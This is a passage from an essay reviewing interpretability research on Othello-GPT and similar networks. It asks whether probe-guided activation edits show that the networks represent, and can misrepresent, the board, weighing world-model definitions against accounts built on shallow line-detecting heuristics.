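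The natural reply to the charge about the mistake is that a state can be wrong whatever caused it. A signpost turned by a vandal misdirects drivers just as badly as one the council installed the wrong way round. Similarly, a cold draught and a finger can bend a thermostat's strip by the same amount, and if the draught makes the strip misrepresent the room's temperature, so does the finger.

This reply is sound as far as it goes, but the signpost already had content before the vandal turned it, because road users share conventions for reading it. Turning it only made that content false. Similarly, an edit can falsify a state that has content, but the falsification cannot be the reason for thinking that the state had content.

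Errors that the network makes unaided would provide better evidence. Othello-GPT's top choice is illegal about once in 10,000 positions, so a million positions should produce around 100 illegal choices. Researchers could check whether the probe misreads the board in those positions and whether the chosen move would be legal on the misread board. They could then edit the network to correct the reading and see whether its choice becomes legal. If it did, the error would have originated in the network rather than in an experimenter's edit. If the probe's readings were usually correct when the choices were illegal, the mistakes would have some other source, and errors produced by editing would have no clear counterpart in the network's ordinary operation.

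The objection about labels rests on an older distinction. Ramsey explains that most people think words and road signs get their meaning from the conventions and interpretations of thinking creatures, while a thought has meaning without anyone giving it one. If "d5 is white" is only a researcher's interpretation of some activations, those activations have at best the kind of meaning a road sign has.

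*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) treats probes and interventions as tools of the human investigator. They are not part of the network, whose internal model exists without them. Changing the labels supports this. If researchers swapped "black" and "white" throughout the probe's training data, the edit once labelled "white" would be labelled "black", but it would still shift the same activations in the same way and raise the scores for c4 and c5. Researchers also can't choose any labels they like, because linear probes work with "mine" and "yours" but not with "black" and "white". That difference comes from how the trained network arranges its activations.

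The labels do not create the pattern that the edits rely on, but that is not enough to make the pattern about discs. Freeborn's own account needs what it calls bridge principles, such as the convention that each token stands for a particular square. People set up that convention, and without such principles the network would only be carrying out an abstract transformation from one set of data to another. Other descriptions of the state might fit the network's behaviour equally well.

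### A definition that excludes trivial cases

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, try to remedy a similar looseness in the term "world model". They want a definition that experiments can check and that does not apply to everything. Their definition divides the network in two at some layer and requires that

$$\varphi_1 = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha$$

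where the small circles mean that the functions apply one after another, from right to left. For Othello, α turns a game into a list of moves, *f*₁ is the part of the network that turns the list into activations, and *g* is a probe that reads a board from them. The function φ₁ goes straight from the game to the board. The equation holds if both routes lead to the same board.

The definition would be trivial if *g* could be any function, because anyone could then call the output of an arbitrary function of the activations a model. Both *g* and φ₁ must therefore belong to classes of simple functions that the researcher fixes in advance, usually linear functions in the case of *g*. The definition also depends on the network's internals rather than its performance, so a program that plays noughts and crosses perfectly from a lookup table has no world model.

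Three further conditions rule out less obvious trivial cases:

- A world model is learned only if no comparably simple function can extract it directly from the input. Counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of some social and geographical facts, so finding such a model inside a language model may reveal little about what the network has done.
- A world model is emergent only if no simple function can extract it from the output. A network that someone trains to measure the sentiment of a text will naturally contain information about sentiment.
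- A world model is causal only if it predicts some varying aspect of the output.

If *f*₂ is the rest of the network and *h* picks out the relevant aspect of its output, the causal condition is

$$h \circ f_2 = \varphi_2 \circ g$$

where φ₂ predicts that aspect from the model's state. The paper's example is a network from 2017 that predicted the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked the sentiment of the review. When researchers fixed the neuron at zero, the network wrote negative continuations, and when they fixed it at one, it wrote positive ones. The neuron does not determine each character, so this model is causal without being causally complete. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg also recommend testing the causal equation on activations that no input would produce, which an edit makes possible.

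The definition rightly excludes Ramsey's examples. A thermostat's input is the temperature of the air around its strip, so a simple function can get the temperature from the input, and the strip's "model" is not learned. The firing pin fails for the same reason, since its input is the position of the trigger. Othello-GPT is more likely to meet the definition. Linear probes on an untrained version of the network got more than a quarter of the squares wrong, which suggests that a simple function of the moves is not enough to recover the board. The legal replies do not determine the board either, since late in a game many arrangements of discs can leave the same single legal move.

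The definition therefore answers the complaint that the word "model" excludes nothing, but it does less to explain how a model could be wrong. After an edit, the probe *g* gives a board with a white disc on d5, while φ₁ gives the actual board, where that disc is black. The mismatch can be stated in the definition's terms, but nothing in the definition makes it a mistake by the network. Where the equations hold only approximately, the authors conclude that the world model explains only part of the network's behaviour. Ramsey holds that the ordinary idea of representing includes the possibility of misrepresenting. To meet that standard, a world model would also need a function, or some other reason why its state ought to match the world.

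### What would follow if the state had content?

In *Map Users and Mapmakers*, Wu (2026) grants that a system has a state with content and uses it to draw inferences, then asks what else the system must be able to do. Two systems could have the same accurate map of six places and the same procedure for finding routes, and answer every question about the map correctly. If both then received full reports about a different network of passages, covering all 15 possible connections between the places, one might draw a new map while the other kept its old one. No test on the old map could have revealed this difference.

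Wu accepts the Othello edits as evidence that the network learned a representation of the board and uses it in prediction. The edits do not show that the trained network could infer another game's rules from examples, choose informative moves to observe, or retain a new representation after a reset. In 2023 the AI researcher Andrew Ng cited Othello-GPT as evidence that language models build world models and, to some extent, understand the world. Wu holds that the evidence supports Ng's claim if "understand" refers to the demonstrated use of the board representation, but that a claim about learning new games would need separate evidence.

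The same paper shows how knowledge of a mechanism can justify predictions about untested cases. Breadth-first search, a standard route-finding method, visits every place one step away, then every place two steps away, and so on. Anyone who knows this can prove that it finds a shortest route on any accurate map of the relevant kind. Someone who understood how Othello-GPT's later layers use the board could likewise predict the results of new edits. A researcher who knew only that a certain push raises the score for c5 would have much weaker grounds for such predictions. But Wu assumes content for the sake of argument and does not choose between theories of what gives a state content, so sceptics can accept the whole argument.

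Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *Beyond World Models*, deny that tracking states amounts to human-like understanding. They cite Douglas Hofstadter's imaginary computer made of dominoes, which tests whether a number is prime. Given the number 641, one particular domino never falls. A model that tracked every domino could explain that this one stayed up because none of the dominoes next to it fell, but it would miss the explanation for the whole pattern, which is that 641 is prime. Similarly, a reader can check every step of a proof without seeing why the steps come in that order. Someone can also picture electrons jumping between orbits without knowing that Niels Bohr introduced the jumps to explain why atoms emit light only at particular frequencies.

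A defender of world models could add "641 is prime" to the states that the model tracks. Gupta and Pruthi reply that this makes the theory impossible to refute, since anyone could patch any failure by adding another abstract state. Their reply works against states that someone postulates after the fact, but less well against states that researchers look for inside a network, because probes and edits can fail to find them. The argument also does not affect the more basic claim about content. A street map can be wrong without understanding anything, so Othello-GPT could misrepresent d5 without understanding Othello. Gupta and Pruthi do not claim that AI models cannot understand, since they allow that models might understand without using world models.

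Freeborn, by contrast, concludes that Othello-GPT has achieved "systematic understanding" of the game and the state of the board. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Freeborn uses a deliberately thin notion of understanding that comes in degrees. A system understands a property of its target if four things hold:

- Part of the system functions as an adequate model of some aspect of the target.
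- That model tracks the property without memorising it.
- Bridge principles connect the model to the target.
- The system can use the model to derive facts about the property, at least approximately.

Freeborn thinks that deep learning systems often meet this standard but usually fall short of an ideal of scientific understanding, because they learn a patchwork of local regularities with few general principles to unite them.

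The first of these criteria assumes that part of the network functions as a model, but Ramsey's challenge was to explain what makes a state function as one. Freeborn also sets aside the wider problem of how states come to be about anything. A sceptic who takes "model" to mean only reliable tracking can therefore agree with Freeborn about Othello-GPT and still deny that an edit makes any of its states false.

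## The view that edits exploit shallow associations

Ramsey's complaint grants that the network's behaviour fits the implanted state, but the objection from shallow associations disputes this. An edit to d5 could change the scores for d3, f3, c4 and c5 as predicted even if the network is not working from a different position, because four unrelated links, each running from a few squares to one move, would produce the same changes. If the network has only such links, no part of it combines the squares into a board, and the edit has no unified state to falsify.

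### Neurons that detect a single line

This view owes much to a 2024 analysis in which Jennifer Lin, Jack Schonbrun, Adam Karvonen and Can Rager studied individual neurons in Othello-GPT. Each MLP contains 2,048 neurons. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream. If the sum is high enough, the neuron activates and adds its own fixed vector to the stream, scaled by its activation.

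Some neurons in the early layers help to work out the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025), which extended the analysis, gives one example. If the latest move is a4 and there are discs on b4 and c4, the neuron pushes the readings for b4, c4 and d4 towards "yours", meaning the colour of the player who has just moved. This is often right, because a disc on a4 often captures along the row. But if a4 captured in another direction instead, later layers have to undo the neuron's effect. The rule applies only to those squares, so the same pattern one row down needs a different neuron.

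Neurons in later layers detect lines of discs that make a move legal. For Black in the example position, d3 is legal because d3 is empty, d4 is white and d5 is black. Lin and colleagues counted 1,036 such patterns on the board. Neurons in layers 4 to 6 (counting from 0) detected about three quarters of them almost without error. Switching off one of these neurons usually made its move less probable and barely affected other moves, though neurons in the last layer mostly held scores down.

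The contributions of all these neurons simply add up. Leaving out the final rescaling, the score for a move *m* is

$$s_m = b_m + \sum_n a_n v_{n,m}$$

where *a* is the activity of neuron *n*, *v* is how much each unit of that activity adds to the move's score, and *b* covers everything else. A legal move scores high because the detectors for its lines outweigh whatever pushes its score down.

This is enough to explain a successful edit of d5 to white:

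| Pattern | Real board | d5 edited to white | Move it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| d3 empty, d4 white, d5 black | present | absent | d3 |
| f3 empty, e4 white, d5 black | present | absent | f3 |
| c4 empty, d5 white, e6 black | absent | present | c4 |
| c5 empty, d5 white, e5 black | absent | present | c5 |

The four detectors could be independent of each other. They would also work on boards that no legal game can produce, because each detector depends on only a few squares, while whether a board is reachable depends on all of them. Othello-GPT's success on impossible boards is therefore weaker evidence for a unified representation of the position than it first appears.

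Lin and colleagues' best guess was that the network had learned a bag of independent heuristics, though they could not rule out a more compact algorithm running alongside them. The architecture gives some reason to expect heuristics. With only eight layers, the network cannot replay a game of up to 60 moves one at a time, as a person could, so it has to work out much of the board in parallel from partial clues.

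### Neurons as logical rules

Singh and colleagues automated the search for such rules. For each neuron they trained a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions whose answers predict how active the neuron will be. The questions could concern the state of each square, the latest move, and which discs it had flipped. Each path through the tree to high activity gives a list of conditions joined by "and", and joining the lists with "or" gives a full description of the neuron. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. When the researchers replaced such neurons with their trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Its predictions became much less accurate when they replaced the neurons with their average activity instead.

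A finer experiment tested whether the same move depends on different neurons in different positions. For each playable square, the researchers chose two lines that could make a move there legal, one diagonal and one along a row or column. They switched off the neurons for one line, then compared positions where only that line was present with positions where only the other was. On the 48 squares outside the central four-by-four block, the move's score fell by an average of 1.85 in positions with the targeted line and 0.68 in positions with the other. The move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34 per cent of positions with the targeted line and 8 per cent of positions with the other.

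So the network identifies a move such as h3 as legal through partly separate routes, rather than through a single internal signal that the move is legal. But in about two thirds of the targeted cases, the probability stayed above a tenth of its starting value, which suggests that the rules leave out much of what the network does.

### One board reached by two routes

If a network works from the position, the order of the moves that led there should make no difference. The opening e6, f6, f5, f4 is legal and ends with the same eight discs in the same colours as the running example, f5, f6, e6, f4, with Black to move in both cases. A network that tracks the board should allow the same nine replies after both openings, and the same continuations after those replies.

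*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into two tests. The compression test takes two openings that reach the same board and samples 30 continuations from the network after the first, using only moves with a probability above 1 per cent. The network fails if any of those moves falls below 1 per cent when the same continuation follows the second opening. The distinction test takes two different boards and looks for continuations that are legal on one but not the other. Recall is the share of these continuations that the network also accepts on one board but not the other. Precision is the share of the continuations the network distinguishes in this way that really are legal on only one board.

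The continuations have to be long because different states can allow the same next moves. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high. A program that always gives every column the same probability doesn't track the board at all, yet more than 99 per cent of its moves are legal because columns are rarely full.

They applied the tests to the two versions of Othello-GPT that Li and colleagues had trained, one on tournament games and one on random legal games:

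| Network | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The championship network almost never treated two move sequences that led to the same board as equivalent. This may be partly due to the 1 per cent threshold. A network that has learned to imitate good players gives legal but weak moves low probabilities, so small differences could push a move across it. A second experiment avoids that problem. The researchers let each network play out games but replaced some of its moves with random legal ones. When they replaced 10 per cent of the moves, only 5 per cent of the championship network's games stayed legal throughout, compared with 97 per cent for the random-game network.

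The championship network had also learned from a far smaller collection, about 140,000 games. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on both collections and found that the number of games greatly affected how often the models chose illegal moves. When trained on all the championship games, the models' top choice was illegal 3 to 14 per cent of the time. With 200,000 random games the rate was 14 to 45 per cent, and with all the random games it was below 0.1 per cent. Yuan and Søgaard conclude from the full results, and from similarities between the models' internal states, that such models do learn the board.

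The amount of training data is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained chess networks and tested them against an opponent that chose the legal moves most likely to provoke an illegal reply. Against a network trained on 16 million human games, this opponent succeeded about 38 per cent of the time after familiar openings and 86 per cent after 60 random opening moves. Even with plenty of data, the network's apparent grasp of the rules depended on positions being similar to those it had seen.

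The same experiments bear on whether a network's errors come from representing the board incorrectly. Another opponent chose moves that made a probe misread the position. When a network trained on 10 million random chess games then made an illegal move, that move was legal on the misread board only 14 per cent of the time. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their 24 networks, the board the probe recovers does not causally affect the next move. But their probes used only the last layer, and the network may have finished using the board by then, so a board represented in earlier layers could still affect the move.

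### The charge against factual edits

The same charge applies to the edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit may have only linked the tower's name to a new answer, so the language model could answer "Rome" while still representing the tower as being in Paris. Ripple tests look for this by checking whether changing one fact in a model also changes the facts that follow from it.

### Rules that need a board

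Defenders of content can point out that some later neurons in Othello-GPT respond to patterns such as "d4 white, d5 black", which do not appear in the list of moves. These neurons therefore depend on earlier layers computing the colours. In Cao's terms, these line detectors look like the users of that information. An edit to d5 works because many of them respond to the same record of that square.

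Two further results from Singh and colleagues support this reply. Decision trees performed about as well on probe readings of the network's activations as on the true board. When the researchers removed the directions that a linear probe used after layer 5, a new linear probe did no better than chance, so the network seems to have no second linear copy of the board at that point. Singh and colleagues themselves describe the rules as resting on an internal world model.

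That record also has more structure than separate readings of each square would need. A standard linear probe has 192 directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built a probe from one vector per square, one vector per state, and a shared map that binds them together. It matched the standard probe's 99 per cent accuracy with just over half the parameters. The directions for "white on d5" and "white on e5" thus share a component for white.

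The record can also serve more than one set of rules. In the *MetaOthello* experiments, some networks learned both ordinary Othello and a variant in which captured discs leave the board and a move only has to touch one of the player's own discs. Probe directions from ordinary Othello changed predictions in the variant nearly as well as directions from the variant itself. This would probably not work if each game had its own isolated links from moves to outputs.

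Othello's rule for legal moves is itself a list of line patterns joined by "or", so a complete set of detectors would implement the rule exactly, however untidy it looked inside the network. The word "heuristic" fits where detectors are missing or fire wrongly. The 2024 analysis is therefore evidence that Othello-GPT doesn't compute the board by one neat procedure, but it is much weaker evidence that the network has no state for d5.

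Yetman adds that a rule is robust or fragile only relative to a range of circumstances. The language model BERT learned to judge that a sentence follows from a premise if all the sentence's words appear in the premise. This rule works on many standard test sets but fails on sets built to break it. Someone explaining BERT's success on the standard sets can reasonably call its behaviour robust, but someone asking whether it understands sentences cannot ignore the failures. By the same reasoning, the championship network is robust in tournament-like play and fragile after random detours, so Yetman's Behaviour condition may hold for it in the first range and fail in the second. Yetman is therefore closer to Harding than the objection to task-relative representation suggested, since both need to say which circumstances count.

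### Where the two views predict different results

**Effects far from the edited item.** Suppose row 4 has an empty square on a4, white discs from b4 to g4 and a black disc on h4, and no other line makes a4 legal for Black. Editing h4 to white should make a4, seven columns away, illegal. If the content view is right, this should work as reliably as an edit to a short line. If the network relies on separate detectors, gaps should appear on long and rare lines. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found that the total probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves rises during the game, reaching about 7 per cent at move 58. Missing rules for long lines could be one reason, but the experiment did not isolate it.

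Editing two squares together can rule out simple one-square associations, but not rules that combine several squares. In the example position, g5 is legal for Black. It stays legal if either d5 or e5 turns white, but not if both do, because row 5 then has no black disc to close the line. If each edited square separately raised or lowered the scores of certain moves, two edits that did not change g5's score individually would not change it together. A network working from the board should reject g5, but so should a complete set of line detectors. Lee and colleagues edited several squares at once and found almost no errors in the predicted legal moves. However, they searched for the best edit strengths separately for each test position, so the result is stronger evidence that suitable combined edits exist than that a single fixed recipe works.

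If the network carries a position forward, a white disc implanted on d5 should still affect its predictions several moves later, unless a capture has changed the disc. If the network instead works out the board afresh from the move list at every move, the false disc should disappear at the next move. That would be evidence against a lasting representation of the board, but the implanted state could still have had content before it disappeared.

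**New tasks.** If a network's internal state represents the board position, it should be useful for more than choosing moves. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave Othello networks small amounts of further training to predict an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, for each board. They then checked whether each network gave the same answer for two move sequences that led to the same board, and different answers for different boards. On scales where 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained on Othello moves scored 0.70 and 0.62. A transformer without that earlier training scored 0.71 and 0.84. The networks already trained on moves tended to group together boards that had the same legal moves. When the researchers trained a network to output whole boards, it often got discs wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged.

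These results favour narrow links to the next move, with two reservations. The networks' top moves were legal only about 90 per cent of the time, far below Othello-GPT's rate. The second score also penalises a network for giving similar boards similar answers, which it might do even if it registered every disc correctly. A more direct test would be to train Othello-GPT further to report how many black discs are on the board, then edit d5 to white in the example position and see whether the answer falls from three to two.

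## Do Othello models play by the implanted board?

Several teams have measured how closely Othello-GPT's predictions follow an edited board. The predictions follow it closely, but the measured fit depends on which layers the researchers edited and how they counted errors.

### The first edits

To edit the board, Li and colleagues first needed a probe that could read it. Their linear probes for black, white and empty got at least 20 per cent of squares wrong at every layer. The error rate of a nonlinear probe, a small network with one hidden layer, fell from 11.3 per cent after the first layer to 1.7 per cent after the seventh, then rose to 4.6 per cent after the eighth. On an untrained Othello model, it stayed near 26 per cent.

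They then applied the gradient edit described earlier to the activation at the last move, repeating it at every layer from a chosen starting layer onwards. Starting at layer 4, with five edits per prediction, worked best.

Their test set had 2,000 cases, each made up of an unfinished game, a square and a new state for that square. Legal play could reach the altered board in only 1,000 of the cases. The researchers compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The edits cut the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 on reachable boards and from 2.59 to 0.06 on unreachable ones.

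They also tried adding a penalty for disturbing other squares, much like the remedy Harding later proposed. With edits starting at layer 5, the average error was 0.22 without the penalty. One of the nine penalty strengths lowered the error slightly, to 0.19, and the other eight raised it to between 0.31 and 0.77. Protecting the other squares may have interfered with the intended change.

### What an average error of 0.12 means

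Suppose *N* moves are legal on the altered board. The researchers listed the *N* moves to which the edited network gave the highest probabilities. They then counted the listed moves that are illegal on the altered board (false positives) and the legal moves missing from the list (false negatives). The list is exactly as long as the set of legal moves, so every wrong entry displaces a right one. If *k* entries are right, the error is

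$$E = (N-k) + (N-k) = 2(N-k)$$

Any case with errors therefore has at least two. An average of 0.12 errors over 1,000 cases is 120 errors in total, so at most 60 cases had errors and at least 94% had none. On the unreachable boards, at least 97% of cases had none.

The scores of 2.68 and 2.59 compare the unedited network's predictions with the altered board, so an edit with no effect would score the same. In the running example, the unedited network's top nine moves should be the nine legal replies on the real board. If d5 turns white, seven of those stay legal, d3 and f3 become illegal, and c4 and c5 become legal but are missing from the top nine, which gives an error of 4. The average of 2.68 corresponds to only 1.3 wrong moves per case.

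This baseline is low because one flipped disc changes few moves. Li and colleagues found that the two sets of legal moves differ by 2.12 squares on average. The error score tends to be higher because a single change can count twice. If an edit makes one of nine legal moves illegal and changes nothing else, the unedited network's top eight will probably include the illegal move and leave out a legal one.

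Most of the list would thus be right even if the edit failed completely, so the score of 0.12 should be compared with 2.68, the score without an edit. The edits removed about 96 per cent of the errors on reachable boards and 98 per cent on unreachable ones. The score also covers replies that should stay legal, so an edit that damaged many of them would have scored worse than no edit.

The score is lenient in one respect, because it takes as many of the network's top moves as there are legal moves and ignores their exact probabilities. Suppose that after the edit to d5, the seven unaffected replies get 12 per cent each, c4 and c5 get 6 per cent each, and d3 and f3 get 2 per cent each. The top nine moves are the nine legal ones, so the error is 0. Yet c4 and c5 have only about half the probability they should have, and d3 and f3 still get some probability although they are illegal. Lee and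 colleagues instead count every move above 1 per cent as predicted legal, which would give two errors here. Li and colleagues also measured how far the predictions were from an even spread over the legal moves, and found a similar trend.

They then used the edits to test which discs a predicted move depends on, changing the occupied squares one at a time and recording how far the move's probability fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost always those that made the move legal. When a move captured two or more discs in a line, only the nearest one mattered. This follows from the rules. If the nearest disc already belongs to the player, the move captures nothing along that line, but if a farther one does, the move still captures the discs before it. So edits that should leave a move legal left its probability high. In the network trained on championship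 games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it had learned to predict good moves as well as legal ones.

### Boards that no game can reach

A network might predict legal moves by recalling what followed similar move lists in training. To test this, Li and colleagues trained a network on 20 million games that never used one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of the game tree. In test games, its top choice was illegal only 0.02 per cent of the time. The network cannot have memorised these games, but different openings can lead to the same board, so the training games may have reached many of the same positions by other routes.

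An unreachable board is one that no sequence of legal moves can produce. *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, Kenneth Li's 2023 essay in The Gradient, gives the example of a board with two separate blocks of discs. Every new disc must land next to a disc it captures, and discs never leave the board, so the discs in a real game always form one connected group. Erasing d5 in the running example would also create an unreachable board, because the four centre squares are full from the start. Black would then have seven legal replies instead of nine, losing d3 and f3.

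If the network could only recall similar games, the game it had actually received would be among the closest matches, so its predictions would stay near the unedited ones, with an error of about 2.59. The measured error of 0.06 is hard to reconcile with that. The unreachable boards are therefore the strongest evidence in these experiments against memorised sequences. They are not evidence against the line detectors described earlier, which would also work on such boards.

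### Mine, yours and empty

The edits of 2022 relied on a nonlinear probe and repeated small adjustments. A much simpler method became possible once researchers classified discs as "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) or "yours" (belonging to the opponent) instead of black or white. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes a neuron that seemed to respond to a white disc on one square and a black disc on another when Black was to move, and to the reverse colours when White was to move. The pattern makes sense if the neuron detects "yours" on the first square and "mine" on the second. This encoding suits Othello-GPT because it predicts moves for both players, and the rules are the same for each once the colours are swapped.

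This also explains why linear probes for black and white failed. Let *t* be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is, and let *m* be 1 for a disc that is "mine" and −1 for one that is "yours". The disc is black exactly when *t* and *m* have the same sign. A linear probe that used these two quantities would have to find numbers *a*, *b* and *c* such that

$$a\,t + b\,m + c$$

is positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two black cases give *a* + *b* + *c* > 0 and −*a* − *b* + *c* > 0, which add up to *c* > 0. The two white cases give *a* − *b* + *c* < 0 and −*a* + *b* + *c* < 0, which add up to *c* < 0. No such numbers exist. Nanda suspects that the nonlinear probe succeeded by learning to combine the player's turn with the owner of the disc.

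Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes on the new labels. The probes classified up to 99.6 per cent of squares correctly, compared with about 75 per cent for probes trained on black and white. The team could then edit the board by adding one vector to the residual stream at each layer. In the running example Black is to move, so the black disc on d5 is "mine", and adding the vector for "d5 is yours" implants a white disc. If White were to move, the same vector would implant a black disc.

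They ran 1,000 test cases with the same error score, and also erased discs as well as flipping them:

| Edit | No edit | Gradient edit | Vector added at each layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.723 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

For the added vectors, at least 95 per cent of flips and 99 per cent of erasures were error-free. The success with erasures is striking because the network's predictions followed the edit even though it contradicted information the network gets almost directly from the move list, namely which squares players have used. The network takes several layers to work out a disc's colour, but a probe could separate empty from occupied squares with 98.9 per cent accuracy straight after the first layer's attention component.

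Nanda and colleagues also changed the board by editing the model's information about captures. A linear probe could identify the discs that the latest move had captured, which are e4 and f5 in the running example. When they subtracted the "captured" vector for one such disc, the predictions moved towards those for a board on which the disc had not changed hands, and the average error fell from 1.686 to 0.486. The effect was weaker than that of flipping the disc directly, but it shows that information about a capture affects the predicted moves as the rules would suggest.

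Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, changed whose turn it was instead of changing a disc. In one example, Baldwin switched the player to move from White to Black after layer 1 of a retrained network. The board reading did not change at once, but over the following layers the network rebuilt it to suit the new turn, with some squares wrong. The final predictions included the right moves for the new player, plus two wrong moves with equally high probability. A direct effect of the edit on the output scores would not explain why the board reading changed.

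Later work has reproduced the main findings in other networks. *MetaOthello* trained new models and again changed their predictions by adding probe vectors at all eight layers, though it warns that editing every layer "may over-intervene". It also cites Yuan and Søgaard's comparison of seven language models as evidence that board representations appear across architectures. That study probed the models and compared their internal states, so it supports the claim that other networks encode the board but doesn't show that they would play by an implanted one.

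### Reaching the wrong disc and reaching several

Adding a vector for one square can affect others. In another example, Baldwin tried to flip a1 from white to black, which should have left the legal moves unchanged. But the probe's directions for a1 and b2 overlapped, and the edit also turned b2 black. The network then gave a low probability to b4, which was legal on the board Baldwin meant to implant but illegal on the board the probe found after the edit.

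A single case is weak evidence, but it suggests a test. Researchers could collect edits that miss their target and check whether the network's predictions fit the intended board or the board decoded by the probe after the edit. If they consistently fit the decoded board, the network would be following its internal state even where that state differs from what the experimenter intended.

The overlap between directions may come from structure that they share. As described earlier, the probe that Lee and colleagues built combines a vector for each square with a vector for each of the three states. To flip a disc, they keep the square's vector *r* and replace the old state's vector with the new one:

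$$\Delta B = r\,(f_{\text{new}} - f_{\text{old}})^{\top}$$

Here *B* is a grid of numbers that records which state goes with which square. The probe's map then converts the change in *B* into a change in the activation. In the running example, the edit keeps the part for d5 and swaps "mine" for "yours".

The shared parts reflect something about the network. When the researchers compressed an ordinary linear probe to the same number of parameters by a generic method, its accuracy fell to 85 per cent, while their own probe's stayed at 99. About 60 per cent of the nearest neighbours of a square's vector belonged to adjacent squares on the board, much more than in two control probes, one trained on random boards and the other on artificial activations.

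The successful edits by Lee and colleagues do little to show that the network itself represents squares and states separately. The new probe yields almost the same directions as the ordinary linear one, so edits along those directions would be expected to work either way. Lee and colleagues explicitly do not claim that the network separates the two. They also excluded boards with disconnected groups of discs, so their near-zero errors do not extend the earlier result on unreachable boards.

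### Later layers restore the true disc

A single edit often does not last to the end of the network. In one example, Li and colleagues flipped a disc at layer 5, but by layer 6 the probe again read its true colour. They flipped it once more and moved on to the next layer, and after a few repetitions the false colour persisted. Kenneth Li's statement in The Gradient that the later layers predict moves "without unwanted influence from the original input sequence" is therefore too strong for a single edit, and at best describes the effect of repeated edits.

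*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* attributes this to the unedited earlier positions, from which later layers can recover the real game. Nanda and colleagues also had to edit several layers to change the predictions reliably. They suggest that information from layers before the edit may remain in the residual stream, or that the network may compensate for disruption, as researchers have observed in language models.

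Restoration shows that the real moves keep influencing the board reading, which both defenders and sceptics can accept. It does not by itself establish that the edited state was an error, as calling it a correction would imply, since a thermostat's strip also returns to its proper shape when someone stops pushing it.

Edits seem to work by changing what later layers compute, and they need enough of those layers to do so. If an edit simply raised some output scores and lowered others, it should work at least as well near the end of the network, where little could undo it. Experiments found otherwise. Li and colleagues could still change the probe's output to the false board in the deepest layers, but the model's predictions did not adapt to it. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, edited one layer at a time and found that edits worked mostly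 in the middle layers. Edits in the last two layers had no apparent effect on the predictions, even though the probes were almost at their most accurate there.

Baldwin found the same pattern with a more drastic edit. A linear probe reads the state of 64 squares from 512 activations. Baldwin inverted the probe to compute 512 activations that would produce the readings for a board from a different game, then replaced the whole activation vector at the last move with them. In about 28,000 tests, overwriting after layer 4 or 5 gave the fewest errors. After earlier overwrites, the network mostly reverted to the original board, while later overwrites left out information needed to find the legal moves. In the example Baldwin shows, the network still clearly separated legal from illegal moves on the new board, though the probabilities were uneven.

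After an ordinary edit that flips one disc, the activation still contains a lot of information that no probe has read, and some of it might be what determines the model's predictions. The overwrite removes all of that information from the last position. Attention can still bring in information from earlier positions, but it concerns the original game and would favour the wrong moves. So if the predictions fit the new board, the inserted readings must be responsible.

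A probe can also read the board accurately when edits based on it fail, which makes successful edits more informative. Hazineh and colleagues trained a single-layer network whose top moves were legal about 95 per cent of the time. A linear probe read roughly 90 per cent of the board's squares correctly, but edits based on the probe did not bring the network's predictions into line with the new board. This is probably because only the final conversion into scores follows that layer, so no later layer can use the board. A network with four layers and one attention head per layer gave results similar to those of the full eight-layer network.

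### Late moves that come before the board

If Othello-GPT always worked from a finished board, probes should find the complete board before the legal moves appear. To test this, Nanda and colleagues applied the network's final conversion step to every layer. They recorded the first layer at which the top *N* moves were all legal and the first at which a probe read all 64 squares correctly. From about move 30 onwards, the legal moves sometimes appeared first, and this became more common as the game went on.

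A few misread squares in a distant corner could make the board seem to be computed late, even if the relevant squares were already correct. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison requiring only 90 per cent of the squares to be correct, and again requiring only the squares that make each legal move playable. The moves still often came before the board near the end of the game. A simpler method may be enough by then, since few squares are empty and each is more likely to be a legal move. A rule that combined "this square is empty" with "opposing discs surround it" would often be right without computing the whole board.

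Yet edits to the board still worked. In 1,000 cases after move 30, adding vectors at every layer cut the average error from 1.988 to 0.112, so at least 94 per cent of cases had no error. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several ways of finding legal moves, or that it makes a rough prediction early and later refines it using the board. Hazineh and colleagues, whose single-layer edits worked mostly early in the game, suspect that the network may rely only on "surface statistics" near the end.

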